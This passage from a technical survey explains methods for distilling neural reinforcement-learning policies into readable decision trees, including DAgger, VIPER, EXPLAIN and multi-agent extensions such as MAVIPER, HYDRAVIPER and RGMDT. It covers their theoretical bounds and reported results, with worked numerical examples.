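Ross and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DAgger does worse than the expert by at most about $uT\epsilon$, plus a constant. Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest error rate any candidate policy could achieve on the situations collected during training. If $u$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is again 0.1%, the main term for a game of 100 steps is 0.2, compared with 10 for plain imitation. But if one mistake can lose the whole game, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the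 bound is then no better than the one for plain imitation.

Kohler and colleagues compared the methods on their large collection of extracted policies. Copies made with DAgger scored higher than those made with plain imitation, both on classic control tasks such as balancing a pole and on simulated robots. The copies nearly always matched their experts on the control tasks, but on the robots and the Atari games, even the best extraction method produced copies that scored below their experts on average.

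### VIPER and its weighting

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. A small tree has to disagree somewhere, so it matters which situations it gets wrong. Bastani and colleagues therefore added a step to the loop in their method, VIPER. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the accumulated data, choosing each situation $s$ with a probability proportional to

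$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return if the expert acts in $s$, and the second term is the expert's Q-value for the worst available action.

Suppose there are two actions, with Q-values of 10 and 9.8 in one situation and 10 and 2 in another. The weights are 0.2 and 8, so VIPER draws the second situation 40 times as often. If the data contain 80 situations like the first and two like the second, each kind makes up about half of the new training set, since 80 × 0.2 and 2 × 8 both equal 16. A tree that errs only on the two critical situations has an error rate of 2.4% on the original data but about 50% on the new set, so CART is now much more likely to add a test that separates them from the rest.

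An exact formula for the return that a copy $\hat\pi$ loses relative to the expert $\pi^*$ motivates the weighting:

$$\text{return}(\pi^*) - \text{return}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The situations $s_t$ are the ones the copy reaches in its own games, so one can find the total loss by adding up the expected return that each of its choices in those games loses, according to the expert's Q-values.

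VIPER weights each state by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. This only approximates the loss in expected return from a copying mistake, because the copy may not choose the worst action. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, although confusing the two good actions lowers the expected return by only 0.1. The tree may then contain unnecessary tests to distinguish those two actions.

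The weighting also requires Q-values. Some networks compute them, but others only output a probability for each action. For those, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. The weight then reflects how strongly the network prefers one action to another, which may differ from how much the choice affects reward. Kohler and colleagues did not apply the weighted method to experts trained with PPO, because those experts lack a Q-function. In multi-agent games, a centralised critic can supply the Q-values, and Milani and colleagues adapt the weight accordingly in their multi-agent versions of VIPER.

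Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER. With high probability, at least one of the policies it produces satisfies

$$\text{return}(\hat\pi) \ge \text{return}(\pi^*) - T\epsilon_w - \text{a small term}$$

where $\epsilon_w$ is the lowest weighted error that any candidate could achieve on the situations collected. The factor $u$ from DAgger's bound has gone because the weights already include the cost of mistakes. A copy can therefore err often in unimportant situations and still have a good bound.

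The proof assumes that the error measure is convex in the policy's parameters, which means roughly that it has no misleading local minima. This doesn't hold for trees, so the guarantee doesn't extend to VIPER, and Bastani and colleagues describe its tree-fitting step as a heuristic. The proof also requires on the order of $\ell_{max}^2 T^2$ rounds, where $\ell_{max}$ is the largest possible weighted error. For a pole-balancing game with 200 steps and a maximum score of 200, that is about 1.6 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. They used 80 rounds for Atari Pong. Even when the guarantee applies, it is of little use if no candidate policy has a low weighted error, as may happen with very small trees.

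### VIPER's results on simple tasks

The 2018 results were nevertheless impressive. In each of these three tasks, both the network and the tree reached the maximum score:

| Task | Inputs | Tests in the tree | Nodes, including leaves | Score of tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | 3 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 5 | 15 | 31 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 7 | 384 | 769 | 21 |

A decision tree needs only one test for cart-pole, the pole-balancing task. For Atari Pong it needs hundreds, even though the inputs are seven or eight quantities describing positions and movements instead of pixels (Bastani and colleagues say seven but list eight). The Pong opponent is a fixed program built into the game, so it can't adapt to a weakness in the tree.

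VIPER's weighting produced much smaller trees than unweighted DAgger on Atari Pong. To score 20 points, DAgger needed a tree with 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed one with 127. To score the full 21, they needed 7,967 and 769. Because the last point made VIPER's tree about six times as large, 20 points may be a better target when people need to read the tree. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

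These results are best seen as a starting point. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, ran VIPER on several small tasks, limited the trees to depth 6, and averaged the scores over three runs:

| Task | Network | VIPER's tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain Car | −98.6 | −97.1 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 283 | 164 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The trees did well on the first three tasks but lost more than 40% of the score on Lunar Lander and DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must use a key to open a door. Both are still small single-agent tasks, far simpler than the larger StarCraft II battles in which VIPER fails. Hu and colleagues' method, which trains a short if-then program without an expert, scored 260 on Lunar Lander and 0.95 on DoorKey. A compact policy can evidently solve both tasks, although the program's conditions are weighted sums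 instead of single-feature tests.

Imitation itself may be part of the problem. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, computed the best possible tree of a given size for 13 small environments. Trees with seven tests came close to the best unrestricted policy in eight of them, and VIPER's size-limited trees did significantly worse than the optimal ones. Vos and Verwer attribute the gap to imitation wasting part of a small tree on situations the finished copy never reaches.

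The expert's labels can also be wrong for a simpler policy. For example, an expert might take a shortcut along a cliff that requires ten precise moves, even though a longer path is safe. A small tree that can't manage those moves should take the longer path. But the labels it learns from are the expert's moves along the shortcut, and the Q-values for the shortcut are higher because they are calculated as if the expert will complete it.

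Vos and Verwer's method avoids this by maximising the tree's own return, but it needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition, which nobody has for a complex game.

### Extraction from stored data

DAgger and VIPER both require the copy to play many games, which isn't always possible. The simulator may be gone or too slow, the agent may work in a real market or factory where a bad copy would do damage, or the recorded opponents may have been people who can't play again. An engineer then has to train the copy on games the expert has already played.

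Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, propose a method for this situation, called EXPLAIN. It uses the advantage of each action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the expert would do. The copy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \hat\pi(a|s)\, A(s,a)\Big] \;-\; \eta \sum_{s}\sum_a \big(\hat\pi(a|s) - \pi^*(a|s)\big)^2$$

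over the recorded situations, where $\hat\pi(a|s)$ and $\pi^*(a|s)$ are the probabilities that the copy and the expert give to action $a$. The first term penalises costly actions and the second penalises any difference from the expert, with $\eta$ setting the balance.

In the earlier example with two actions, the worse action has an advantage of −0.2 in the first situation and −8 in the second. A copy that takes it 10% of the time loses 0.02 in the first and 0.8 in the second, which is again 40 times as much. But EXPLAIN accounts for the loss from each action separately. With Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, its first term hardly penalises the second-best action, while VIPER would give the whole situation a high weight.

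Each record in the stored data needs the Q-value of every action, as well as the observation and the action taken. An ordinary game log is therefore enough only if the engineer still has a network that can compute the Q-values. The copy is a linear policy that gives each action a probability. Dispoto and colleagues train it by gradient methods, which don't work directly on an ordinary tree.

The objective comes from a lower bound on the copy's performance:

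$$\text{return}(\hat\pi) - \text{return}(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \text{expected advantage} \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\, D^2$$

$D$ is the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over the actions, in the situation where they differ most. The bound is valid but extremely loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D^2$ is 495,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below about 0.014. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in even one situation, $D$ is 2. Dispoto and colleagues replace the worst-case difference with a sum of squares and set $\eta$ by hand, so they don't optimise this exact bound. The theory explains why the objective has two terms, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular copy will play well.

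EXPLAIN was tested on three tasks, including a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions, many of which apply the same or nearly the same force. With three to ten recorded games, the full objective gave a higher average score and less variation than the imitation term alone. The method should do well on this kind of task, because the imitation term penalises a copy for choosing an equivalent action with a different number. In a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, the imitation term was enough by itself.

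The third task was financial trading, where the expert was a set of boosted trees, a large model that is hard to read. The copy's weights revealed a useful and simple rule that the expert roughly followed, which was to buy when buyers offered more volume at their best price than sellers did at theirs, and to sell short when the opposite held. The rule was profitable in simulation, though the result would be more convincing if the simulation had included transaction costs.

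None of the three tasks involved several learning agents, and Dispoto and colleagues did not compare EXPLAIN with DAgger or VIPER. Their method also does not solve the problem of drift, because all the data come from the expert's games and may not show how to recover from the copy's mistakes. An engineer who can run the game and query the expert should therefore probably start with DAgger or VIPER.

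### Rounds, data, depth and the final tree

For DAgger and VIPER, someone has to choose the number of rounds and the amount of data per round. Published settings vary widely:

| Source | Task | Rounds | Data per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Super Tux Kart | 20 | about 1,000 steps |
| Ross and colleagues | Super Mario Bros. | 20 | 5,000 steps |
| Bastani and colleagues | Atari Pong | 80 | 10 games |
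| Milani and colleagues | Physical deception, separately fitted trees | 50 | 50 games of 25 steps |
| Milani and colleagues | Predator-prey, separately fitted trees | 100 | 100 games of 25 steps |

It usually makes sense to split a fixed number of games into more rounds, because the games each new copy plays reveal its own mistakes and a tree takes little time to fit. The number of rounds doesn't have to be fixed in advance. One of Milani and colleagues' methods stops early when further rounds bring no noticeable improvement.

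Very poor early copies can fill the data with useless situations, such as hundreds of steps with Mario stuck in the same place. Ross and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the expert choose some of the actions during data collection, halving the expert's share every round. The average distance rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030.

Tree depth has more effect on readability. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) grow from about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 to about 4,200 at depth 20. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for growing trees too deep for a person to work through. It is sensible to fit trees at several depths and plot score against size.

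An alternative is to grow a large tree and then prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with up to 1,024 leaves, remove the branches the policy visits least, and replay the game after each cut. If the return falls too far, they restore the branches, since a rarely used branch can be crucial. This reduced a CartPole tree to six leaves without lowering the return. In most environments, the return held steady at first, then dropped sharply as pruning continued.

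A larger tree doesn't always score higher. On a version of Lunar Lander, a pruned tree with 117 leaves averaged 149 points and one with 32 leaves averaged 206, although scores varied so much between games that part of this difference may be chance. Pruning also can't make up for what the unpruned tree failed to learn. On half-cheetah, the tree scored only 5,023 before any pruning, compared with the network's 8,898.

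The guarantees for DAgger and Q-DAgger apply only to some policy in the sequence, so the last tree may not be the best. VIPER therefore tests its trees on additional games, as Chen and colleagues describe, and returns the one that performs best. This works well when the tree will replace the expert. An engineer who wants to explain the expert should instead choose the tree that best matches the expert's actions in new games, giving extra weight to situations where a wrong action would badly hurt the result.

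When an engineer tests many trees and picks the one with the best score, that score overstates how well the tree plays. Suppose 80 trees all win exactly half their games in the long run, and the engineer tests each on 50 games. The luckiest will probably win about two thirds of them. The engineer should therefore test the chosen tree on new games and report that result.

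## Copying a team together

VIPER and DAgger train a copy on situations from its own games. In a team game, something also has to control the copy's teammates. Using the expert networks, the obvious choice, can work very badly when the copies are small trees.

In physical deception, two defenders have to cover two targets. Suppose each expert defender goes to whichever target its teammate has left open. A tree for the first defender may be too small to account for both targets and the teammate, and may end up with a single rule, to go to the real target. During training, the tree plays beside the second expert, which covers the other target, and the team succeeds. The training loop then looks up what the first expert would have done in these games. The first expert would also have gone to the real target, because its teammate was covering the other one, so the tree matches its expert and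 loses no reward.

Copying the second defender in the same way can easily produce the same rule. Each tree then has an individual performance ratio of 1, but a team that uses both trees sends both defenders to the real target in every game. This leaves the other target open and shows the intruder where to go, so the team's joint ratio is 0.

This example is invented and extreme, but its cause is general. Every training game included an expert that made up for the tree's crude rule, so the two defenders never went to the same place in the data.

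### IVIPER: each copy plays among experts

Milani and colleagues call the simpler of their two methods IVIPER. It applies VIPER to each agent separately:

1. Play games in which agent $i$ uses its latest tree and all other agents use their expert networks.
2. Record the observations of all agents, and label them with the experts' actions.
3. Add these records to agent $i$'s own data, and draw a training set in which situations with a high weight appear more often.
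4. Fit a new tree and go back to step 1.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that plays best alongside the experts.

The weight of a situation $x$ is

$$w_i(x) = V_i(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a^*_{-i})$$

where $a^*_{-i}$ are the actions the other agents' experts would take. This is VIPER's weight with the teammates' actions filled in, which is necessary because a centralised critic needs everyone's action to compute a Q-value. It measures how much the team could lose if agent $i$ alone made the worst possible move.

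IVIPER in effect treats the other agents as part of the environment. Milani and colleagues recommend it when only one agent needs a readable policy, or when the agents don't need to coordinate. Saulières likewise notes in his survey that extending VIPER to several agents gives a good tree for each agent but does not account for how they coordinate.

The weight can also be zero in a situation where the team needs someone to act. Suppose a team of two agents gets 10 if at least one of them presses a button and 0 otherwise, and both experts press it. If the second expert is certain to press, the first agent's choice makes no difference, so its weight is 10 − 10 = 0. The same is true for the second agent. IVIPER therefore never draws this situation as training data for either tree, and both trees may fail to press the button.

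### MAVIPER: trees that grow together

In MAVIPER, Milani and colleagues' second method, the trees of a team grow side by side:

1. Play games in which every agent uses its latest tree, and label each situation with all the experts' actions.
2. Draw a training set for each agent, again by weight.
3. Add one level of tests to the first agent's tree, then one to the second agent's, and so on in turn until all the trees reach the depth limit.
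4. Before adding each level, predict which actions the teammates' finished trees will choose in each recorded situation, and drop the situations that too few of the trees would get right.
5. After the last round, return the set of trees from whichever round played best as a team.

Step 4 has to predict the teammates' actions because their trees are still incomplete. For each teammate, MAVIPER follows the unfinished tree down to the branch that the situation reaches, fits a temporary tree to all the data in that branch, and uses the temporary tree's action as the prediction. In the experiments, a situation stayed in the data if at least $N-1$ of $N$ agents were predicted to match their experts, which means at least two of three agents or at least one of two defenders.

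One agent's correct action may achieve little if its teammates choose badly, so this filter keeps a small tree from using its few tests on those situations. The drawback is that the filter drops situations that are hard for most of the trees, and some of those may be critical.

MAVIPER also changes the weight, which in a fully cooperative game becomes

$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i(x, a^*_i, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})\Big]$$

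The average covers all the actions the other agents could take, not just the ones experts would take. This fixes the problem in the button example. If the teammate presses, the first agent's choice is still worth nothing, but if the teammate doesn't press, it is worth 10. Both cases are equally likely, so the weight is 5.

However, the new formula can give less weight to situations where agents have to split up. Suppose the team gets 10 if two agents go to different targets and 2 if they go to the same one, and the first expert goes left while the second goes right. IVIPER's weight for the first agent is 10 − 2 = 8. MAVIPER averages this difference over the teammate's possible moves. The difference is still 8 when the teammate goes right, but it is 0 when the teammate goes left, because going left is then the first agent's worst move. The average is therefore 4. MAVIPER's weight is highest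 where an agent's own move matters whatever the others do, but coordination also involves situations where the best move depends on what the others do.

In games with opponents, MAVIPER grows trees jointly only within a team and averages over the opponents' actions. Joint growth makes no difference for a team of one, such as the intruder in physical deception, so the two methods are the same in that case.

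### How the two methods compare

Milani and colleagues tested both methods in physical deception, in predator-prey, and in cooperative navigation, where three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The experts were trained with MADDPG, the centralised-critic method of Lowe and colleagues. Trees had a maximum depth of 2, 4 or 6. Each extraction method ran ten times with different random seeds, and each resulting policy played 100 games. The seeds varied only the extraction, so the error bars don't show how much the results would change with different expert networks.

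When one tree joined a team of experts, MAVIPER and IVIPER scored about equally in most settings. At depth 6, MAVIPER's individual ratio was above 0.75 in all three games, and so was IVIPER's, except for the intruder in physical deception. The methods differed notably for the predators at depth 2, where only MAVIPER came close to the expert.

The methods perform differently when trees replace the whole team. The table shows results at depth 4 against expert opponents, with the joint ratio in brackets.

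| Team replaced by trees | Measure | Experts | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Share of games with both targets covered | 0.90 | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.32 (0.36) | 0.26 (0.29) |
| Predators | Catches per game, more is better | 2.54 | 1.37 (0.54) | 0.88 (0.35) | 0.61 (0.24) |
| Prey | Catches per game, fewer is better | 2.54 | 2.78 (0.91) | 3.36 (0.76) | 5.82 (0.44) |

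The gap between MAVIPER and IVIPER is by far the largest for the defenders, as one would expect in a game that depends on splitting up. Even MAVIPER's predators make only about half as many catches as the experts. In predator-prey, MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER was statistically significant only for prey at depth 2 and predators at depth 4. In cooperative navigation, it was significant at every depth, although the individual ratios were similar.

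To see where the defenders' advantage came from, Milani and colleagues computed how much each input contributed to the depth-4 trees in five of the ten runs. MAVIPER's first defender relied mostly on the position of the second target, and its second defender on that of the first. IVIPER's defenders both relied mostly on the position of the real target. These trained trees show the same pattern as the example at the start of this section. Importance scores show only which inputs a tree uses, and Milani and colleagues offer this split between defenders as a hypothesis about why MAVIPER does better, but it fits the success rates well.

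The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. When scored by total reward instead of success rate, plain imitation at depth 6 gave the best individual defenders, and the three methods' full teams were about level. The defenders' reward depends partly on how well the intruder plays, so a poor defender can earn as much as a good one if they face different intruders. Success rates can also mislead. The expert intruder reached the real target in 62% of games against expert defenders and in 71% against MAVIPER's trees, but in only 58% against trees from an older method whose defenders never covered both targets. Those defenders probably moved so aimlessly that they gave the intruder no clues.

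In an ablation on one game at one depth, the researchers removed one component at a time and found that both the predictions and the new weights contributed to the defenders' success, especially as a team. MAVIPER also differs from IVIPER in gathering its data from games in which all agents use trees and in selecting trees as a set, but the researchers did not test the effects of these two changes. In the example of the two defenders, either change would have exposed the problem on its own.

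### HYDRAVIPER: shared data, separate trees

MAVIPER is slow because it has to keep predicting what unfinished trees will become. Chen and colleagues therefore moved the coordination out of the tree-fitting step and into the data. In their method, HYDRAVIPER, all members of a team learn from the same training set, and an ordinary algorithm such as CART fits each tree separately. The weight of a situation is

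$$w_Z(x) = \bar Q_Z(x, a^*) - \min_{a_Z} \bar Q_Z(x, a_Z, a^*_{-Z}), \qquad \bar Q_Z = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{j \in Z} Q_j$$

where $\bar Q_Z$ is the average Q-value of the members of team $Z$, $a^*$ are all the experts' actions, and the minimum runs over every combination of actions the team could take. Agents outside the team keep their experts' actions. The formula measures how much worse off the team would be if all its members acted in the worst possible combination.

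The two invented situations show how the three weights differ:

| Situation | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split up: 10 for different targets, 2 for the same target | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Backup: 10 if at least one agent presses the button, otherwise 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

HYDRAVIPER gives both a high weight. The disadvantage is that a situation counts equally for every member of the team. If one agent is about to collide with something and another is safely at the far end of the field, the second agent's tree also trains heavily on that moment, even though that agent's action hardly matters then.

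HYDRAVIPER saves time in two further ways. The first is to record fewer games of training data in the early rounds, when the trees play badly and reach situations that good trees never will. After a first round of expert games, HYDRAVIPER counts the recorded steps whose weight is close to zero and collects only enough new games to replace them, up to a fixed maximum. If 500 steps have near-zero weight and a game lasts 25 steps, the next round has 20 games. The weights of recorded steps don't change between rounds, because they depend only on the experts' Q-values, which are fixed. Recording fewer games early leaves more for later rounds, when the trees are better.

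The second saving comes in choosing the final trees. After 100 rounds there are 100 candidate sets, and testing all of them equally spends many games on sets that are clearly bad. HYDRAVIPER treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. After a few games with each candidate, it always tests the one with the highest value of

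$$\hat\mu_m + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln B}{n_m}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_m$ is candidate $m$'s average score, $n_m$ is the number of games it has played, $B$ is the total number of test games, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for candidates with few games, whose average is still uncertain. With $B = 5{,}000$ and $c = 4$, the bonus is about 1.38 after 18 games and 0.41 after 200. A candidate that averages −5.5 after 18 games therefore ranks ahead of one that averages −5.0 after 200, because their averages plus bonuses are −4.12 and −4.59.

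The theory behind this rule requires a much larger constant than the one Chen and colleagues used. For cooperative navigation it would be about 220, but 4 worked best in practice, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply. The rule also needs a large budget, because each candidate first plays $2 \ln B$ games, rounded up. With 5,000 test games and 100 candidates, this takes 1,800 games and leaves 3,200 to allocate. With 1,500 games, the smaller budget in the experiments, it takes all 1,500. In the traffic tests, the formula as written requires more games than the whole budget, so Chen and colleagues can't have run the rule there exactly as described.

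### HYDRAVIPER's scores and running times

Chen and colleagues repeated two of the particle-world games and added two traffic simulations, based on real roads in Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each agent controls the signals at one intersection, and a team does well if queues stay short. The Cologne simulation has three intersections and the Ingolstadt simulation has seven. Chen and colleagues knew of no interpretable method of this kind that had been applied to a larger coordinated team. All trees had a maximum depth of 4, and each method ran ten times.

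| Game and measure | Experts | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| running time in seconds | | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 |
| Physical deception, defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| running time in seconds | | 2,017 | 11,782 | 1,174 |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
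| running time in seconds | | 33,841 | 37,504 | 13,652 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
| running time in seconds | | 75,710 | 52,317 | 11,204 |

In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER matches MAVIPER's performance in three and a half minutes instead of almost six hours. Both fall well short of the experts, with penalties about 18% higher (a joint ratio of 0.85). With a tenth of the training games and 30% of the test games, HYDRAVIPER's penalty stays at 144.8, while MAVIPER's rises to 153.7.

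This result also casts doubt on MAVIPER's central idea, because HYDRAVIPER's teams play just as well even though its tree-fitting step ignores the teammates' trees. In these games, training all the trees on the situations that matter to the team and picking them as a set is apparently enough. Chen and colleagues' ablation supports this, since going back to IVIPER's weights made the trees worse in both cooperative navigation and Cologne. The difference was smaller in Cologne, where scores vary more from run to run.

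In physical deception, the intervals for all three methods overlap. Chen and colleagues measured reward, which separates good and bad defenders poorly in this game, so the overlap does not necessarily contradict Milani and colleagues' success rates of 0.76 and 0.32.

MAVIPER has the longest average queues of the three methods in both cities, so its advantage over IVIPER does not carry over to traffic. The two methods' intervals overlap, though, so their order could be due to chance. Plain imitation failed, with average queues of 138 in Cologne and 169 in Ingolstadt.

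HYDRAVIPER's trees did better than the networks in Ingolstadt by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance, so the trees and networks must sometimes choose different signals. Chen and colleagues measured performance and running time, but not how often the two chose the same signal.

In cooperative navigation, trees of depth 4 beat those of depth 2 and 3 and were slightly better than those of depth 5. The same held in the other games. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller budget they used for this comparison didn't supply enough data to coordinate deeper trees.

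### Dividing a large team

Computing HYDRAVIPER's weight requires searching every combination of the team's actions, and each added agent multiplies the number of combinations. Ten intersections with four signal settings each would require checking $4^{10}$ combinations, more than a million, for every recorded situation. The seven intersections in Ingolstadt have 1,944 combinations.

Chen and colleagues therefore divide large teams into smaller ones. They represent the agents as points in a network, with stronger links between agents that are closer together, and use a standard algorithm to cut the network into parts of similar size while breaking as few strong links as possible. In Ingolstadt, the links are roads, and the algorithm divides the intersections into neighbouring groups of three and four. The group of three has 27 combinations of actions and the group of four has 72. Searching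 all seven intersections together would cover 27 × 72 = 1,944 combinations, but searching the two groups separately covers only 27 + 72 = 99.

Using fewer games cut the running time by only 20%, from about 6,490 seconds to 5,182, presumably because most of the remaining time goes to simulating the traffic and fitting the trees. The trees performed about as well as before. Grouping agents at random saved just as much time but produced worse and much less consistent trees, so it matters which agents stay together.

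Dividing the team brings back part of IVIPER's weakness. HYDRAVIPER computes each group's weight as if the other group acted like the experts. If one intersection in each group could relieve the same traffic jam, neither group's weight reflects what happens when both fail to do so. Seven intersections on one road are a mild test of this problem, since some published traffic simulations have hundreds.

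### RGMDT: grouping observations by their Q-values

None of these three methods promises anything about how much return the trees will lose. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, set out to provide such a promise. (Jingdi Chen, the first author, is not the Rex Chen behind HYDRAVIPER.)

They start from the fact that a tree gives the same action to all observations that end in the same leaf. This is harmless if the same action is best for all of them. So the method first groups observations whose Q-values have a similar pattern across actions, and then builds a tree that reproduces the groups. For each observation, it lists the Q-values in a vector, with an entry for each combination of actions and teammates' observations. It compares two vectors $u$ and $v$ by their cosine distance:

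$$D(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Take an agent that can go left or right. Q-values of (10, 2) and (5, 1) have a distance of 0, since going left is five times as valuable in both cases. Between (10, 2) and (2, 10), the distance is 0.62. Only direction counts, so an observation where a mistake would cost 8 and one where it would cost 0.08 can be identical by this measure. VIPER's weights exist to tell such cases apart.

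The trees again grow in turn:

1. For one agent, collect observations and compute their Q-value vectors with the critic.
2. Train a small network to sort the observations into groups with low cosine distances and similar sizes.
3. Use a support vector machine to find the weighted sum of inputs that best separates the groups, and make it the next test in the tree.
4. Do the same for the other agents, with Q-values that assume the first agent follows its new tree.
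5. Go back to the first agent, update its Q-values for the others' trees, and add another level.

MAVIPER predicts the teammates' finished trees, whereas RGMDT uses the trees as they currently are and corrects the Q-values after every change.

### The bound on lost return

The main theorem states that the average return lost by replacing $n$ experts with trees is at most a constant times

$$n\, Q_{max} \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1) - 1}}$$

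where $Q_{max}$ is the length of the longest Q-value vector and $\epsilon$ is the average cosine distance between an observation's vector and the centre of its group. Chen, Mei and colleagues call $L$ the maximum number of leaves. The formula makes more sense if $L$ counts all the nodes of a full tree, because $\log_2(L+1) - 1$ is then its depth: 1 for three nodes and 3 for fifteen.

For $L = 3$, the denominator is 1 and the bound is $n\,Q_{max}\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For $L = 15$, the bound is 0.58 times as large. With two agents, $Q_{max} = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.04$, the bound is 4 for the smaller tree and about 2.3 for the larger one, leaving out the constant. A larger tree thus appears to lower the bound in two ways, since it usually also has a smaller $\epsilon$.

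The proof has several problems of varying seriousness. One lemma states that observations form a metric space under cosine distance. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and cosine distance does not. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance between adjacent vectors is 1 − cos 45° ≈ 0.29, so the detour through 45° totals about 0.59, while the direct distance from 0° to 90° is 1.

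Chen, Mei and colleagues concede in their appendix that the triangle inequality may not strictly apply, and suggest the term "pseudometric" instead. But a pseudometric has to satisfy the inequality too. An easy fix is to use the square root of the cosine distance, which *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) points out is a proper metric. The detour is then 1.08. Up to a constant factor, that square root is the Euclidean distance between the vectors after scaling them to equal length, so the "non-Euclidean" space in the paper's title is closer to ordinary Euclidean space than the name suggests. The error does not affect the bound, because its proof never uses the triangle inequality.

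The proof doesn't justify dividing the bound by the tree's depth. It derives a loss of at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,Q_{max}$, times a constant, for one agent and one round of growth, then divides by the number of rounds. The resulting bound can't hold for every tree. If a tree loses some return, adding tests on an input unrelated to the game, such as the background colour, makes the tree deeper without changing its actions or how mixed its groups are. The loss and $\epsilon$ stay the same while the bound shrinks, so with enough of these tests the bound falls below the true loss. The bound has a similar problem with lopsided trees. The paper says they can need up to $L-1$ rounds and calls this the worst case, yet dividing by more rounds gives a better bound.

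The paper also states the effect of tree size in three different ways. The last two columns show the number that multiplies $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in each version.

| Where it appears | Effect of tree size | $L = 3$ | $L = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | $1/\sqrt{\log_2(L+1)-1}$ | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| End of the proof in the appendix | $1/(\log_2 L + 1)$ | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Discussion of the experiments | $\sqrt{\log_2 L + 1}$ | 1.61 | 2.22 |

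In the third version, the bound gets worse as the tree grows.

The bound still holds without the division by depth, as a constant times $n\,Q_{max}\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong (2023) had derived it a year earlier, in *RGMComm*, for agents that send each other short messages. When every observation in a group gets the same action, the only possible loss comes from the part of each observation's Q-value vector that is perpendicular to the group's centre. The length of that part is at most about $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ times the length of the vector. Replacing the agents one at a time adds one such loss per agent, which gives the factor $n$. Larger trees can still reduce the bound, but only by making the groups more uniform.

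Even this version applies poorly to separate trees, because in RGMComm agents receive the labels of their teammates' groups before they act, and the expert in the comparison sees all observations. Suppose only the first of two agents can see which target is real, and the second agent has to guard it. A tree for the first agent with one leaf per target sorts its observations perfectly, so $\epsilon$ is 0 and the bound on lost return is also 0. That is correct if the second agent receives the leaf's label, but without it the second agent's tree can only guess and will be wrong half the time, and the bound doesn't count the return lost this way.

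The bound is also very loose. It limits the loss in average reward per step, but Q-values sum rewards over many steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, Q-values can reach 100, while the loss per step cannot exceed 1. With two agents, a $Q_{max}$ of 100 and a constant of 1, the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below 1/40,000. Like VIPER's theory, it is best read as motivation for the training objective, which here is to keep the groups uniform.

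### RGMDT's results in mazes

Chen, Mei and colleagues tested RGMDT on teams of two and three agents that had to reach a goal in a maze at the same time, without hitting obstacles or each other. The agents could not observe the goal or their teammates. With two leaves per tree, RGMDT completed the two-agent task and all the other methods, including MAVIPER, failed. With four leaves, RGMDT was the only method to complete the three-agent task. With four or more leaves, its reward was close to that of the expert networks. They ran each experiment three to five times.

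An ablation in a multi-agent maze measured the contribution of each part:

| Version | Mean reward | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.0 | Yes |
| Single-feature tests from CART instead of weighted sums | 26.2 | No |
| Without grouping by Q-values | 23.9 | No |
| Without growing the trees in turn | 16.3 | No |

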